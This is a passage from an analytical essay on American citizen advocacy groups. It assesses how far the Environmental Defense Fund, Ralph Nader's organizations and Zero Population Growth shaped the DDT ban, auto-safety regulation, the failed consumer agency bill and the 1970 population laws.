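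EDF had less success with suspension, which EPA refused in March 1971. A scientific committee that the companies had requested then confirmed DDT's hazards and recommended either suspension or a rapid reduction in use. The D.C. Circuit made EPA reconsider, but EPA refused again, and DDT remained on sale throughout the proceedings. The court did help to keep them moving. In *Environmental Def. F., Inc. v. Environmental Pro. Agcy* (1973), the judges recalled that they had "in effect" given EPA until 15 April 1972 to hold meaningful proceedings.

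### The hearing and the order

The hearing opened in August 1971 at the request of 31 companies that made DDT products. It lasted seven months and produced 9,312 pages of transcript, with testimony from 125 expert witnesses. Lawyers from EDF and EPA's pesticides office argued against DDT, while USDA argued for keeping it in use. In April 1972 the hearing examiner sided largely with DDT's defenders and recommended that all "essential" uses continue.

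Ruckelshaus conducted the final review himself, though he would normally have delegated it, and overruled the examiner on 14 June. His opinion in *Consolidated DDT Hearings* (Ruckelshaus, 1972) found that DDT persisted in soil and water, spread far from where people used it and accumulated in the food chain. He considered the possibility that it caused cancer in people "remote and unquantifiable", but serious enough that continued use needed a clear public benefit. He found none, because safer substitutes existed for nearly all the crops at issue.

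He accepted the evidence on eggshells from three senior researchers, whom he identified as EDF's witnesses, and pointed out that the chief witness against them was a graduate student with limited training in statistics. This is the best evidence that EDF influenced the decision itself as well as the timetable. EPA's lawyers might have called the same scientists, but EDF had been calling such experts to testify for several years.

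Ruckelshaus gave EDF only part of what it wanted. He left open the possibility of using DDT on onions, sweet peppers and stored sweet potatoes, and he allowed public-health and quarantine uses. The order did not cover exports. He also delayed the ban until 31 December so that farm workers could learn to handle methyl parathion, the main substitute. Methyl parathion broke down faster than DDT but was much more likely to poison the people applying it.

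The pesticide companies and EDF both appealed, with EDF objecting to the remaining uses. EDF also joined the companies' main case to oppose them. On 13 December 1973 the D.C. Circuit rejected both appeals because substantial evidence supported the order. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA*, the court accepted that the facts might also have supported the opposite decision. So although the law had forced EPA to begin a case against DDT, it probably did not require a ban.

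The order held up reasonably well against later requests for exceptions. EPA let growers in Washington and Idaho use DDT against the pea leaf weevil and the Forest Service use it against a tussock moth outbreak. In 1975 the agency turned down Louisiana's request to use 2.25 million pounds on cotton.

### The 1972 pesticide act

The Federal Environmental Pesticide Control Act, which extensively amended FIFRA, became law on 21 October 1972, four months after the DDT order. It required pesticides to work without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment" and gave EPA stronger powers to regulate them. It also let EPA exempt state and federal agencies from the rules in an emergency.

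Ruckelshaus made his decision under the older law, although the order and the act came so close together that a reader could easily mistake them for a single victory.

There is little reason to credit EDF with the statute. EPA's history describes the act but gives EDF no part in it. In its prospectus, EDF described its work as advocacy "before courts and regulatory agencies" and did not mention Congress. Congress also had its own complaints. In 1969, a House committee criticized USDA for failing to cancel products that it had reason to think hazardous, and for waiting for positive evidence of harm.

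EDF's lawsuits may have indirectly helped the bill pass by showing how slowly the old procedure worked, but establishing that would take evidence from the people who drafted or sponsored the bill. The DDT campaign shows that an organization could force an agency to use an existing statute, but the present evidence doesn't establish whether EDF helped to pass a new one.

### Other explanations for the order

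American DDT use peaked in 1959, eight years before EDF's incorporation, so at least the start of the decline was not EDF's doing. According to EPA's history, use fell from about 80 million pounds that year to just under 12 million in the early 1970s, a drop of 85 percent. EPA attributes this to insects' growing resistance, better alternatives, public concern and government restrictions. USDA put use in 1970 at about 25 million pounds, which would make the drop closer to two-thirds, but Ruckelshaus declined to rely on that figure without further explanation.

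But the remaining use might have lasted for many years. About 86 percent of the DDT sold in 1970 went on cotton, and the companies defended that business through a seven-month hearing and several appeals. Three years after the order, Louisiana alone requested nearly a fifth as much DDT as the whole country had used in 1970, according to EPA's figures. Insect resistance and substitutes had evidently not ended the demand.

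The federal government had also been restricting DDT for years, as EPA's history sets out.

| Date | Federal action | EDF at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1967 | USDA cuts its own spraying from 4.9 million acres in 1957 to just over 100,000 in 1967 | Did not exist until October 1967 |
| November 1967 to April 1969 | USDA cancels use against house flies and roaches and on more than 17 crops | Active in the states, with no federal petition yet |
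| November 1969 | USDA moves to cancel use on shade trees and tobacco, in water, and around houses and gardens | Had petitioned three weeks earlier |
| August 1970 | USDA cancels use on 50 food crops, on livestock and in buildings | Had won *EDF v. Hardin* less than three months earlier |
| January 1971 | EPA sends notices for all remaining uses, including cotton | Had won *EDF v. Ruckelshaus* eight days earlier |

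The first two rows show that officials would have gone on restricting DDT to some extent without EDF. The cancellations of 1969 and 1970 may have been partly a response to EDF's petition and lawsuit, though USDA was already moving toward them. None of these steps covered cotton, the main remaining use, which was included only when the court required cancellation notices for all uses. EDF's contribution therefore looks largest for cotton.

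State bans leave a similar gap. By 1975 eight states had outlawed DDT except in emergencies and another 18 had restricted it, but Texas, Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas, all major cotton states, were not among them. EDF also deserves part of the credit for at least one of the bans, Wisconsin's, because its scientists testified at length there.

Older conservation groups also played a real part in the campaign. EPA's history lists Audubon, the National Wildlife Federation and the Izaak Walton League alongside EDF as groups that went to court over DDT from 1967 onwards. Some of them joined the federal case, and the State of New York intervened on the same side. The older groups might eventually have brought that case themselves, but Audubon turned down the Long Island group's invitation in 1967 and did not become a co-petitioner until two years later, after EDF had shown that litigation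 could work.

The creation of EPA is the hardest rival explanation to rule out. *Early history of EPA* (2015) notes that Ruckelshaus was following a route several states had already taken, and that the ban enhanced the activist image he wanted for the agency without doing prohibitive political damage. On this view, EPA had its own reasons to ban DDT and might have done so without EDF. Its record in 1971 gives some reason to doubt this, because it sent the cancellation notices only after a court ordered it to and twice refused to suspend sales. But the agency was five weeks old when the court ruled, so nobody can know what it would have done on its own.

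EPA's part in the final decision is much clearer. If President Nixon's reorganization had left pesticides with USDA, the decision would have been made by a department that had just spent seven months defending DDT. USDA would also have had an examiner's recommendation in DDT's favour and a court willing to accept either result. EDF would still have obtained its hearing, but farmers would probably have kept using DDT on cotton.

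## Case history: Nader's network, founded after the auto-safety law

The Environmental Defense Fund used a statute that Congress had already passed. Ralph Nader, then a freelance lawyer and writer, helped to get a new one passed, the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The groups he founded afterwards worked on how the government carried out the act and on later bills. The most important of those bills, which would have created a federal consumer agency, failed.

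### A bill already on its way

Before 1966 the federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states, more than half of which had no vehicle-inspection law. The industry blamed crashes on drivers and roads. In April 1959 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a senator, and Nader, a recent law graduate, each published a magazine article that blamed the cars as well. Moynihan, then an assistant secretary of labor, hired Nader in 1964 as a part-time consultant at $50 a day, according to *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021), a history for the Federal Highway Administration.

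Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on traffic safety on 22 March 1965, eight months before *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out. His subcommittee held 11 hearings in a year and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Nader advised the subcommittee without pay while he was writing the book, so the book's influence on Congress is hard to separate from the influence he already had there.

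Nader also worked through journalists. He gave James Ridgeway of *The New Republic* the information for an article on the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors car that tended to go out of control. According to Pop History Dig, a popular-history website, the article prompted the publisher Richard Grossman to ask Ridgeway for a book, and Ridgeway told him that Nader had the material. In *NHTSA's Past and Potential* (2006), Nader recalled working with reporters for months as the story developed.

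The book came out in November 1965 and sold steadily but not spectacularly. On 2 March 1966 President Johnson sent Congress proposals for vehicle safety standards, and committee chairmen in both houses introduced them as bills. The Senate version, S. 3005, became the act. General Motors did not admit to investigating Nader until a week later, so the scandal cannot explain why the administration proposed a law.

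### What the scandal changed

Shortly before the book's release, General Motors had hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something to discredit Nader. The detectives asked his friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether his Lebanese parentage had made him anti-Semitic. Nader testified before Ribicoff's subcommittee on 10 February 1966. The next day two men followed him into a Senate office building, where a guard became suspicious and a police lieutenant asked them to leave. When the subcommittee's staff director, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff he thought the incident had ensured that a strong auto safety bill would pass.

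On 22 March the company's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader at a hearing shown live on national television. The book then became a bestseller.

Sonosky's word "strong" seems to have mattered most. The administration's bill let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to set standards. Ribicoff wanted to make them compulsory. According to the University of Delaware Library, the Senate Commerce Committee strengthened the bill over the industry's opposition. The House version was tougher still, and most of it survived negotiations with the Senate. *Automotive News* called the result much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier.

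The Senate passed its version by 76 votes to 0, and the House approved the final text by 365 to 0. Given these margins, Congress would probably have passed some car-safety law in 1966 even if General Motors had left Nader alone. The scandal more likely affected what the law required, since the carmakers had lost much of their standing to argue for a weak law.

Nader fits Wilson's description of a policy entrepreneur, but he had a good deal of help: a senator who was already holding hearings, a staff director who knew how to use a scandal, and an administration bill to strengthen. Nader (2016) seems to agree, since he thought it very doubtful that a young author could get the same response from the Congress of 2016, which he said had too few members like Ribicoff and Commerce Committee chairman Warren Magnuson.

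Several other laws followed while Nader was still working largely alone. EBSCO's *Ralph Nader*, a reference biography, credits his work with inspiring acts on meat inspection in 1967, gas pipelines in 1968 and coal mines in 1969. "Inspiring" is a loose claim, and each law has its own history, but much of the legislation people associate with Nader dates from before he had a lobbying organization.

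### Students, royalties and a settlement

In January 1968 Andrew Egendorf, a student at Harvard Business School, and a friend wrote to Nader offering to work for him that summer. Nader may already have had the idea of recruiting students. He recruited seven, including Egendorf, to investigate the Federal Trade Commission, the agency responsible for stopping deceptive advertising. They interviewed officials until the chairman, Paul Rand Dixon, threw one of the students out of his office and required his approval for any further interviews.

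The students reported in January 1969 that the agency missed violations and seldom used its powers, and they called for Dixon to resign. President Nixon then urged the American Bar Association to do its own study, and that September it reached even harsher conclusions. Dixon resigned, and his successor reorganized the agency. Pop History Dig treats this as a success for the students. They probably did start the process, but a Republican president had his own reasons to want a Democratic chairman gone, and the bar association was much harder to dismiss than seven students.

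More than 100 students took part the next summer, working from Nader's new Center for Study of Responsive Law. In 1970 more than 30,000 applied for 200 jobs. According to the Ralph Nader entry in the *Encyclopedia of the Consumer Movement*, Nader paid for those jobs with his earnings from publishing and public appearances.

General Motors supplied the other well-known part of the start-up money. Nader had sued the company in November 1966 over the detectives, and in August 1970 it settled for $425,000 without admitting wrongdoing. Nader promised to spend whatever remained after expenses on monitoring the company, and said that General Motors was "financing their own ombudsman". EBSCO says the settlement paid for the student team of 1969, but the money came a year later, so it could have helped only the groups he started from 1970 onwards.

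Like most of the citizen groups in Walker's survey, Nader's network started with outside money, but its patrons were unusual. One was Nader himself, who lived cheaply on the proceeds of his bestseller, and the other was a company that paid to end a lawsuit. The book therefore contributed to the organizations more through the income and fame it brought Nader than by moving readers to organize.

The Center for Auto Safety, which Nader and the publisher of *Consumer Reports* set up in 1970, worked on the same subject as the book. Most of the other new groups worked on different subjects, and one family of them raised money in an unusually clever way.

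Nader and a young lawyer named Donald Ross proposed that student public interest research groups, or PIRGs, hire professional staff to keep the work going when students had exams, went on holiday or graduated. If a majority on a campus voted for a group, the college would add a fee of $2 to $5 a year to every student's bill, and students who objected could tick a box to avoid paying. *The Citizen Movement Expands*, a chapter from a sympathetic history on Nader's website, describes how the plan took hold at the seven schools of Oregon's state college system after he spoke there in 1970. In Minnesota, 60 percent of a student body of 42,000 signed petitions for a group within two weeks.

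The fee did much to solve Olson's problem. Once a campus had approved a group, the fee worked like compulsory union dues, except that students could avoid paying if they made the effort. If all 42,000 in Minnesota had paid, the group would have received between $84,000 and $210,000 a year.

By 1987 the New York group had 76 full-time professional staff, 20 campus chapters and a budget of $2.5 million. Groups eventually operated in more than twenty states, together claimed over a million supporters, and also raised money door to door. They did not open a joint lobbying office in Washington until 1983, too late for the fight over the consumer agency.

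Public Citizen raised money from the general public. It was probably founded in 1971, the date that both it and EBSCO give. The alternative date of 1972 may come from its legal arm, the Litigation Group, which Nader and the lawyer Alan Morrison started that year. Congress Watch, which did the lobbying, grew out of a 1971 project in which hundreds of students tried to profile every member of Congress. Three other arms worked on health research, energy (mainly against nuclear power) and the cooperative buying of heating oil.

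According to EBSCO's biography, Nader refused foundation grants and preferred small contributions from individuals. If so, Public Citizen is a partial exception to Walker's pattern. But neither the biography nor the encyclopedia entry gives Public Citizen's early donor numbers or budgets, so they don't show how soon dues and small gifts could support it without Nader's own money.

### Car safety after the act

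The act created the agency that became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Congress mainly wanted it to write standards for all new cars and to make companies develop safety technology they would not have developed otherwise. The agency could also require companies to notify owners of defects, but few people expected much from recalls.

Within about a decade the agency had largely reversed these priorities. In *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst blamed the legal environment rather than pressure from carmakers or other interest groups. They summarized and extended the argument in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017).

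The act allowed companies to challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. Judges then asked for real-world evidence that the technology was practicable, which could hardly exist for equipment not yet in general use. NHTSA lost six of the ten cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978. In the most damaging case, in 1972, Chrysler challenged a rule requiring airbags or other automatic protection. The court accepted most of the rule but sent it back because the agency had not specified the crash-test dummies precisely enough.

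That decision left one alternative, a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seat belts. It appeared in 1974 models, and drivers hated it. Congress banned the device the same year, although supporters estimated it could save ten thousand lives annually.

The government had a much easier time securing recalls. Courts let it establish a defect by showing that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, without proving that anybody had been hurt. The 1974 law that banned the seat-belt device also made companies repair defects free of charge. The number of recalled vehicles rose from about 15 million in 1966–1970 to more than 39 million in 1976–1980.

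Mashaw and Harfst doubt that this did much for safety. In a 2008 federal study, vehicle failure accounted for only 2.4 percent of crashes. Unlike a good standard, a recall generally can't protect people when the driver makes a mistake.

Coglianese (2013) told a Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Cary Coglianese* that the agency had never abandoned rules. He agreed that its output fell, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in its first decade to 19 in the next. But its safety regulations grew from 218 pages in 1976 to 572 in 2002, and their inflation-adjusted cost per car nearly tripled between 1968–1978 and 1991–2001. He also noted that the recall totals include many recalls that companies began themselves. He thought a maturing program, weaker public support and changing budgets explained the trends better than lawsuits did.

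Mashaw and Harfst answered that about 98 percent of the measured cost in 2001 came from standards already in effect for 1974 cars or from airbag and side-impact upgrades to two of those standards. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the airbag requirement of the 1990s was a new regulation or a delayed old one. Both sides accept that the agency wrote far fewer rules after its first decade, which is when Nader's groups were there to push it.

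In 1974 the Center for Auto Safety asked NHTSA to recall the Ford Pinto, whose fuel tank could rupture and burn in a rear-end collision. The petition alone was evidently not enough, since the recall came only in 1978, after a magazine exposé had made the car notorious. Joan Claybrook, who had run Congress Watch, led the agency from 1977 to 1981, and in some of those years more cars were recalled than sold in the United States. Her appointment may have been among the network's larger effects on car safety, though it depended on Jimmy Carter winning the presidency.

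Publicity sometimes worked faster. On a visit to Japan in 1970, Nader and Claybrook found that Japanese carmakers met 30 American safety standards in cars for export but only a few of them in cars sold at home. They wrote to the prime minister and held a press conference, and according to *The Citizen Movement Expands*, the companies immediately agreed to meet the American standards in Japan.

The groups also went to court when they thought a standard was too weak. Mashaw and Harfst found that NHTSA lost only one case over its rules between the mid-1980s and 2015, and that it was brought by people the rule was meant to protect. In that case, *Public Citizen v. Mineta* (2003), the court struck down a rule on tyre-pressure warnings because it let carmakers choose a system that would miss many underinflated tyres. The case resembles EDF's early victories because Congress had already ordered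 the agency to act, and the lawsuit made it do so properly.

The groups have no clear claim to the lives that safer cars have saved. The Nation's *On 50th Anniversary of Ralph Nader's Unsafe at Any Speed* reports the Center for Auto Safety's figure of 3.5 million lives saved by 2014. That figure assumes that without regulation, deaths per mile driven would have stayed at the 1966 rate. A NHTSA study credited vehicle safety technology with saving 328,551 lives between 1960 and 2002. It also estimated that the death rate for people in cars and light trucks would have fallen by more than half over that period even without the technology.

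The agency's figure is the more believable of the two, but it may still overstate what regulation achieved. Every life-saving technology the agency tied to a passenger-car standard had been on sale before the standard required it. Standards that originated by the early 1970s accounted for nearly all the lives saved, and the largest gains followed later laws that required people to wear seat belts. Nader's campaign for the act deserves some credit for those standards, but most of his groups were too new to have had much influence on them.

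### The consumer agency bill

Nader called a proposed federal consumer agency the most important consumer issue of the decade. A White House memo by Kendall (1975), *S. 200, The Senate Consumer Protection Act of 1975*, describes a body that would argue for consumers before other agencies and in court but could not make companies change their practices. In effect, the government would have paid for some of the work that Nader's groups were doing with donations.

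Some version of the bill came before every Congress from 1970 to 1978. The votes below come mainly from a briefing by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute.

| Congress | House | Senate | What stopped the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1970 | No floor vote | Passed, 74–4 | House Rules Committee |
| 1971–1972 | Passed, 344–44 | No final vote | Filibuster |
| 1973–1974 | Passed | No final vote | Filibuster |
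| 1975–1976 | Passed, 208–199 | Passed, 61–28 | President Ford's veto threat |
| 1977–1978 | Rejected, 189–227 | No floor vote | House vote |

A filibuster lets a minority of senators block a bill by prolonging debate. After the first filibuster, Nader (1972), in *Nixon and Big Business Block Consumer Bills*, accused the White House of lobbying alongside companies to defeat the bill. During the 1974 debate, he wrote in *The Battle Over the Consumer Protection Agency* that the US Chamber of Commerce and the Grocery Manufacturers Association were among those seeking enough senators to block it.

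The prospects looked much better in 1977. President Carter was ready to sign the bill, and the House leadership supported it. Some 150 consumer, labour, elderly and citizen groups also supported it, according to *1978 Agency for Consumer Protection* (2022), a reposted essay by a supporter. Harris polls showed the public in favour by two to one, and more than 100 companies backed the bill.

The bill first ran into trouble in committee that May. The Harvard Crimson's *Consumers Rain Nickels on Congress* reports that the committee approved it 22 to 21, and only after Vice President Walter Mondale telephoned Democrats on the morning of the vote. A Chamber of Commerce lobbyist said some of those Democrats had agreed to let the House debate the bill but would not vote for it there.

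Nader's side responded with a campaign in members' districts. The agency's proposed budget was $15 million, or about five cents for every American, so the organizers asked people to send wavering representatives a nickel and a letter. Nader also threatened to campaign in person against members who gave in to business. His colleague Mark Green admitted, "We have never gone into the districts in a systematic political way." The network had been winning attention in Washington for nearly a decade but was only now trying to show members that their own voters cared.

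The Chamber already had members in every district and told them the agency would burden them. On 8 February 1978 the House rejected the bill by 227 votes to 189. The next morning the National Association of Manufacturers told its members that business deserved "all the credit", in a message that Common Dreams (2023) reproduces.

In *Post Mortem on the Consumer Agency's Defeat*, Nader also attributed the defeat to business. He wrote that representatives repeatedly told him they did not object to the bill but could not afford to lose business contributions. His best example was Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat who voted against the bill after supporting a stronger version in 1971, 1974 and 1975. Bennett told Nader he still thought well of the bill but did not want "Chamber of Commerce types" challenging him in a primary.

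Both sides had reasons to exaggerate. The manufacturers' association wanted its members to feel that their dues were well spent, and Nader was arguing for public financing of election campaigns. Some opponents gave reasons of principle. Nick Rahall, a West Virginia Democrat, said in a statement (Office of Congressman Nick Rahall, 1978) that government should be "made better, not bigger", and that existing agencies should already be doing this job. A politician who had given in to lobbyists might say this, but so would many people who sincerely believed it.

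The table shows that the bill's majority in the House had already shrunk from 300 votes to 9 by 1975, which suggests that lobbying in 1977 and 1978 was only part of the explanation. Some members may also have supported the bill earlier to please consumers, when a filibuster or a veto was likely to stop it. Once Carter was willing to sign it, a vote in favour could have helped make it law.

Olson's theory would have predicted most of this. Few people would write letters about an agency that cost each of them a nickel, whereas the companies expected it to oppose them in one proceeding after another. A two-to-one majority in a poll does not show how many people would change their vote over the issue. Nader's uncompromising style may also have hurt the effort; Daugherty, writing for History.com, says it made political coalitions harder to build.

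### Did the groups weaken the government they relied on?

The historian Paul Sabin makes a broader criticism in *Public Citizens: The Attack on Big Government and the Remaking of American Liberalism*. According to a 2023 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, his argument starts with the agencies of the 1930s, which Congress trusted to use their own judgment. By the 1960s, many liberals believed these agencies served the industries they were supposed to control. Nader and his allies thought better appointments would not fix this, so they wanted laws with deadlines and detailed instructions, and a right for citizens to sue when officials failed to follow them.

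Each of these safeguards was reasonable on its own, but on this account their combined effect was to make government action slow and risky, including on projects that liberals later wanted, such as public transit and wind farms. The groups sued the government far more often than companies. In its first two years, the Sierra Club Legal Defense Fund filed 70 of its 77 lawsuits against government bodies. A law firm with about a dozen employees delayed the Trans-Alaska oil pipeline for several years.

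Nader also regularly attacked politicians on his own side, because he thought they were more likely to listen. His 1970 report on air pollution, *Vanishing Air*, accused Senator Edmund Muskie, the leading Democrat on the issue, of giving companies a licence to pollute. This example can be used against Sabin, however, because it is hard to see how the attack weakened the government's powers. Muskie went on to set a 1975 deadline for cleaner cars, half the time that the Nixon administration and the carmakers wanted, in the toughest pollution law Congress had passed until then. The report was at most one cause, since the first Earth Day and a week of filthy air over the East Coast had also put pressure on him that year.

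Congress also expanded the trade commission's powers after its humiliation. The network spent most of the 1970s trying to create a new federal agency, which suggests that its members had not given up on government. Business defeated the proposed agency by campaigning against bureaucracy. A defender of Sabin could reply that years of reports on lazy and corrupt officials had made that campaign more persuasive. That is possible, but showing it would require evidence from the members of Congress who changed their votes.

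The history of car safety only partly supports Sabin. If Mashaw and Harfst are right, lawsuits stopped an agency from doing its main job. But companies and trade associations brought all six cases that NHTSA lost in its first decade, using a right to sue that Congress had written into the 1966 act before Nader had any groups. At most, citizen groups influenced how judges treated agencies. EDF had urged judges to examine officials' decisions closely and demand their reasons, and judges who learned to do that in bird scientists' lawsuits could apply the same scrutiny in Chrysler's.

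The reviewer judges the movement less harshly than Sabin's argument might suggest, concluding that it did a lot of good and that some side effects were inevitable. The review is not always reliable. The reviewer describes EDF as modelled on Nader's organizations, although EDF incorporated before he recruited his first students. The reviewer also says car-safety standards have grown steadily tougher because Nader had won over the public, whereas Mashaw and Harfst found that recent standards mostly require what carmakers were already doing.

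Some statistical evidence contradicts the idea that lawsuits paralyse agencies. Coglianese cites a study of federal rules from 1983 to 2006 in which agencies that faced more litigation issued their rules somewhat faster than others. Agencies that are sued often may also be larger and more experienced, so the study does not prove that litigation is harmless. It also does not cover construction projects, where Sabin's argument is most convincing. A lawsuit that delays a regulation leaves the old rule in force, but one that delays a railway or a wind farm for long enough can prevent its construction.

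## Case history: Zero Population Growth and the laws it did not win

Ralph Nader's groups formed too late to influence the car-safety act. Zero Population Growth (ZPG) came closer to the usual story, in which a book leads to a group and the group then wins a law. ZPG began in 1968, the year Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, and had more than 30,000 members by 1971. Congress passed two population laws in 1970, while the group was growing fast, but work on both laws began before ZPG had a mass membership. Neither law adopted ZPG's main aim of stopping U.S. population growth.

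### From paperback to membership

Ehrlich ended the book by telling readers to write to officials and church leaders, organize action groups and win over their friends, according to *Zero Population Growth*, a student history paper (Snell, 2003). Richard Bowers, a Connecticut lawyer, seems to have followed roughly this advice. *Population Connection*, SourceWatch's wiki profile of the group, credits him with suggesting the organization he founded with Ehrlich and Charles Remington, a Yale professor.

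From January 1970, Ehrlich promoted both the book and the group on *The Tonight Show*, as Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis (2018) describe in *Malthus at the Movies*. He appeared more than 20 times, according to The Conversation. Snell writes that membership jumped from a few hundred to over 30,000. If she is right, the book may have recruited few people until Ehrlich appeared on television. But the appearances also sold books, so it is hard to separate the effect of the book from that of television. The first Earth Day, in April 1970, probably also brought in members.

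The best source on the group's size is Tillock's 1976 dissertation, *Group Size and Contributions to Collective Action*, which she wrote with the national office's cooperation.

| Date | Members | Chapters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | A few hundred | | Snell |
| 1970 | | More than 100, on campuses | Time |
| 1971 | 35,000 | More than 400, local and state | Olszynko-Gryn and Ellis |
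| 1971 (peak) | 37,000 | | Tillock |
| 1975 | About 12,000 | | Tillock |
| December 1998 | More than 50,000 | | Snell |

Most of the conflicts between sources are minor. The two membership figures for 1971 could come from different months, and the two chapter counts cover different years and different kinds of chapter. The historian Derek Hoff dates the group to 1969 in his encyclopedia entry *Zero Population Growth*, but Tillock says it was incorporated in late 1968, and most other accounts agree with her.

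*The Population Bomb* had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971. Even if every ZPG member had bought one, fewer than 2 percent of buyers joined. Olson would have expected a small share, and membership dues were low, at $15 a year in the mid-1970s, or $8 for students.

### Who joined, and why

Larry Barnett surveyed samples of Zero Population Growth's members by mail in September 1970 and April 1971, and reported the second survey in *Zero Population Growth, Inc* (Barnett 1974). Tillock gives the response rates as 87 and 73 percent, which are unusually high for postal surveys, so the answers probably describe the membership fairly well.

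Almost half of ZPG's members were students, and fewer than 1 percent belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. Members were richer, better educated and more politically active than other Americans, and 43 percent belonged to another environmental organization. This overlap suggests that other groups had already organized many of the people ZPG recruited, as Jenkins's theory would predict. Only 5 to 10 percent of members were active in a chapter. Most just paid dues and read the newsletters, much as McCarthy and Zald described.

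The members also disagreed about what the government should do. Although they overwhelmingly thought that abortion and vasectomy should be legal, they did not agree that the government should limit family size, and only about half supported tax changes that would penalize large families.

Tillock surveyed the smaller group that remained in 1975. She wrote to about 370 members, deliberately including a large share of leaders, and got usable replies from 87.5 percent. She wanted to test Olson's claim that people in large groups contribute mainly for private benefits that outsiders can't get. When she asked for their most important reason for belonging, more than 87 percent chose a public benefit, such as preventing population growth. Fewer than half of her tests supported Olson's theory.

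These results are weaker evidence against Olson than they seem. People who have paid dues for years may prefer to give a public-spirited reason, and a survey of members cannot show why other people didn't join. When Tillock asked members an open question about what they personally gained, 42 percent said information, the most common answer. A third mentioned helping to influence action on population. Tillock thought the private and public motives were too mixed to separate, since members wanted the information partly to lobby with it.

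ZPG's money came about equally from dues and additional contributions. It seems to have depended less on patrons than most of Walker's citizen groups did, at least by the mid-1970s, though some of the contributions may have been large gifts.

### What the group asked for

An early ZPG flyer, *Zero Population Growth*, called for "the one or two child family", but the group's legislative program was much broader. The main demands below come from Tillock's description of the group and Time's account of the young campaigners of 1970.

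| Demand | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A national policy of ending population growth | President Nixon endorsed a gradual transition in 1969 and a federal commission proposed measures in 1972, but Congress never adopted the policy | Failed |
| An end to income-tax deductions for each child | ZPG was still asking for this in the mid-1970s | Failed |
| Birth control for everyone who wants it | Congress funded family planning in December 1970 | Passed, mainly for other reasons |
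| Legal birth control, including by post | Congress rewrote an 1873 ban on mailing contraceptives in 1970 | Passed, with ZPG's share uncertain |
| Abortion law reform | The Supreme Court decided *Roe v. Wade* in January 1973 | Came from a court, not from ZPG's lobbying |
| Stricter control of immigration | Immigration kept rising | Failed |

ZPG also wanted land-use planning and complete equality between the sexes, goals too broad to match with a single law. Its chapters set their own state and local aims, such as laws against selling or developing public beaches.

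ZPG used lawsuits as well as lobbying, but it had no equivalent of the pesticide statute that the Environmental Defense Fund used against DDT. No federal law required officials to limit population growth, so courts had no such duty to enforce, and ZPG needed new legislation to achieve its central aim.

Of ZPG's demands, the national policy failed most clearly, and it was also the closest to Ehrlich's book. Ehrlich had little patience with ordinary family planning. "Well-spaced children will starve, vaporize in thermonuclear war, or die of plague", he wrote, just as unplanned ones would. He hoped that incentives and penalties would reduce births enough, but he did not rule out compulsory sterilization. The family planning act of 1970 left the number of children entirely to parents, so it can hardly be counted as the law his book demanded, although ZPG did want what it provided.

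### The two laws of 1970

ZPG may have influenced Congress quickly. William Ryerson, who was involved with the group in its early days, told Snell in 2003 that it lobbied extensively and that one result was Congress rewriting the ban on mailing contraceptives. But he was an insider recalling events 33 years later, and the ban was already outdated when Congress rewrote it in 1970, five years after the Supreme Court's contraception ruling in *Griswold*.

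The claim is easier to test against the two larger measures, the population commission and the family planning act, because their dates are clear.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1952 | John D. Rockefeller III founds the Population Council, which promotes research and family planning |
| 1963 | Senators Ernest Gruening and Joseph Clark introduce a bill to expand federal family planning research, and two years of hearings follow |
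| 1966 | President Johnson promotes federal family planning services in a message to Congress |
| Late 1968 | ZPG incorporates |
| 18 July 1969 | Nixon asks Congress for a population commission and calls for family planning services for everyone who wants but cannot afford them |
| January 1970 | Ehrlich begins appearing on *The Tonight Show* |
| 16 March 1970 | Nixon signs the commission act |
| December 1970 | Nixon signs the family planning act |

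ZPG was less than a year old when Nixon proposed the commission, and the act creating the commission became law only two months after Ehrlich's television appearances began. In *Statement on Signing the Family Planning Services and Population Research Act* (1970), Nixon recalled that Congress had acted promptly on his proposal. A new group with little political weight is unlikely to have caused that prompt action. The book had been out for more than a year when Nixon made the proposal and could have added to the concern behind his message, but so could two decades of work by demographers, foundations and officials. Rockefeller, who chaired the commission, had been working on the subject for almost twenty years.

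The family planning act also began long before ZPG. EBSCO's *Family Planning Services and Population Research Act Extends Reproductive Rights* traces it to the Gruening and Clark bill and to Johnson's war on poverty. Hoff adds that the government was already making grants for family planning at home and abroad by the mid-1960s. The 1970 act enlarged that effort. Time's *Environment* (1970) reported a three-year budget of $382 million, including $236 million for grants to family-planning clinics, mainly to help low-income people. The act's text describes the services as voluntary. A U.S. Congress report lists research, training and a new Office of Population Affairs among the bill's other purposes.

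The act's supporters in Congress had their own reasons and sources of information. Creators' *The Apocalyptic Anti-Human Vision That Inspired Title X*, a column by an opponent, attributes the law to George H. W. Bush, then a Republican congressman from Texas. It also quotes another Republican, Frank Horton of New York, who warned of an "impending disaster" from population growth and said a task force had reached this view through its own research and from experts at its hearings. Horton's language was nearly as alarming as Ehrlich's, so Ehrlich's book, rather than his organization, may have helped make such warnings respectable.

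The best argument that ZPG made a difference is that it gained members throughout 1970, while Congress considered the bill, and organized letter-writing campaigns that may have won some votes or discouraged some opponents. But the bill had the president's support, help from members of both parties and seven years of preparation. Congress would very probably have passed some version of it without ZPG.

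### How the momentum ended

ZPG lost about two-thirds of its members between 1971 and 1975. In Tillock's sample, two-thirds of the members had belonged since 1971. If that held for the whole group, about 8,000 of the 37,000 members from 1971 had stayed. The true number was probably lower, because Tillock oversampled leaders. ZPG also attracted few lasting recruits after its 1971 peak.

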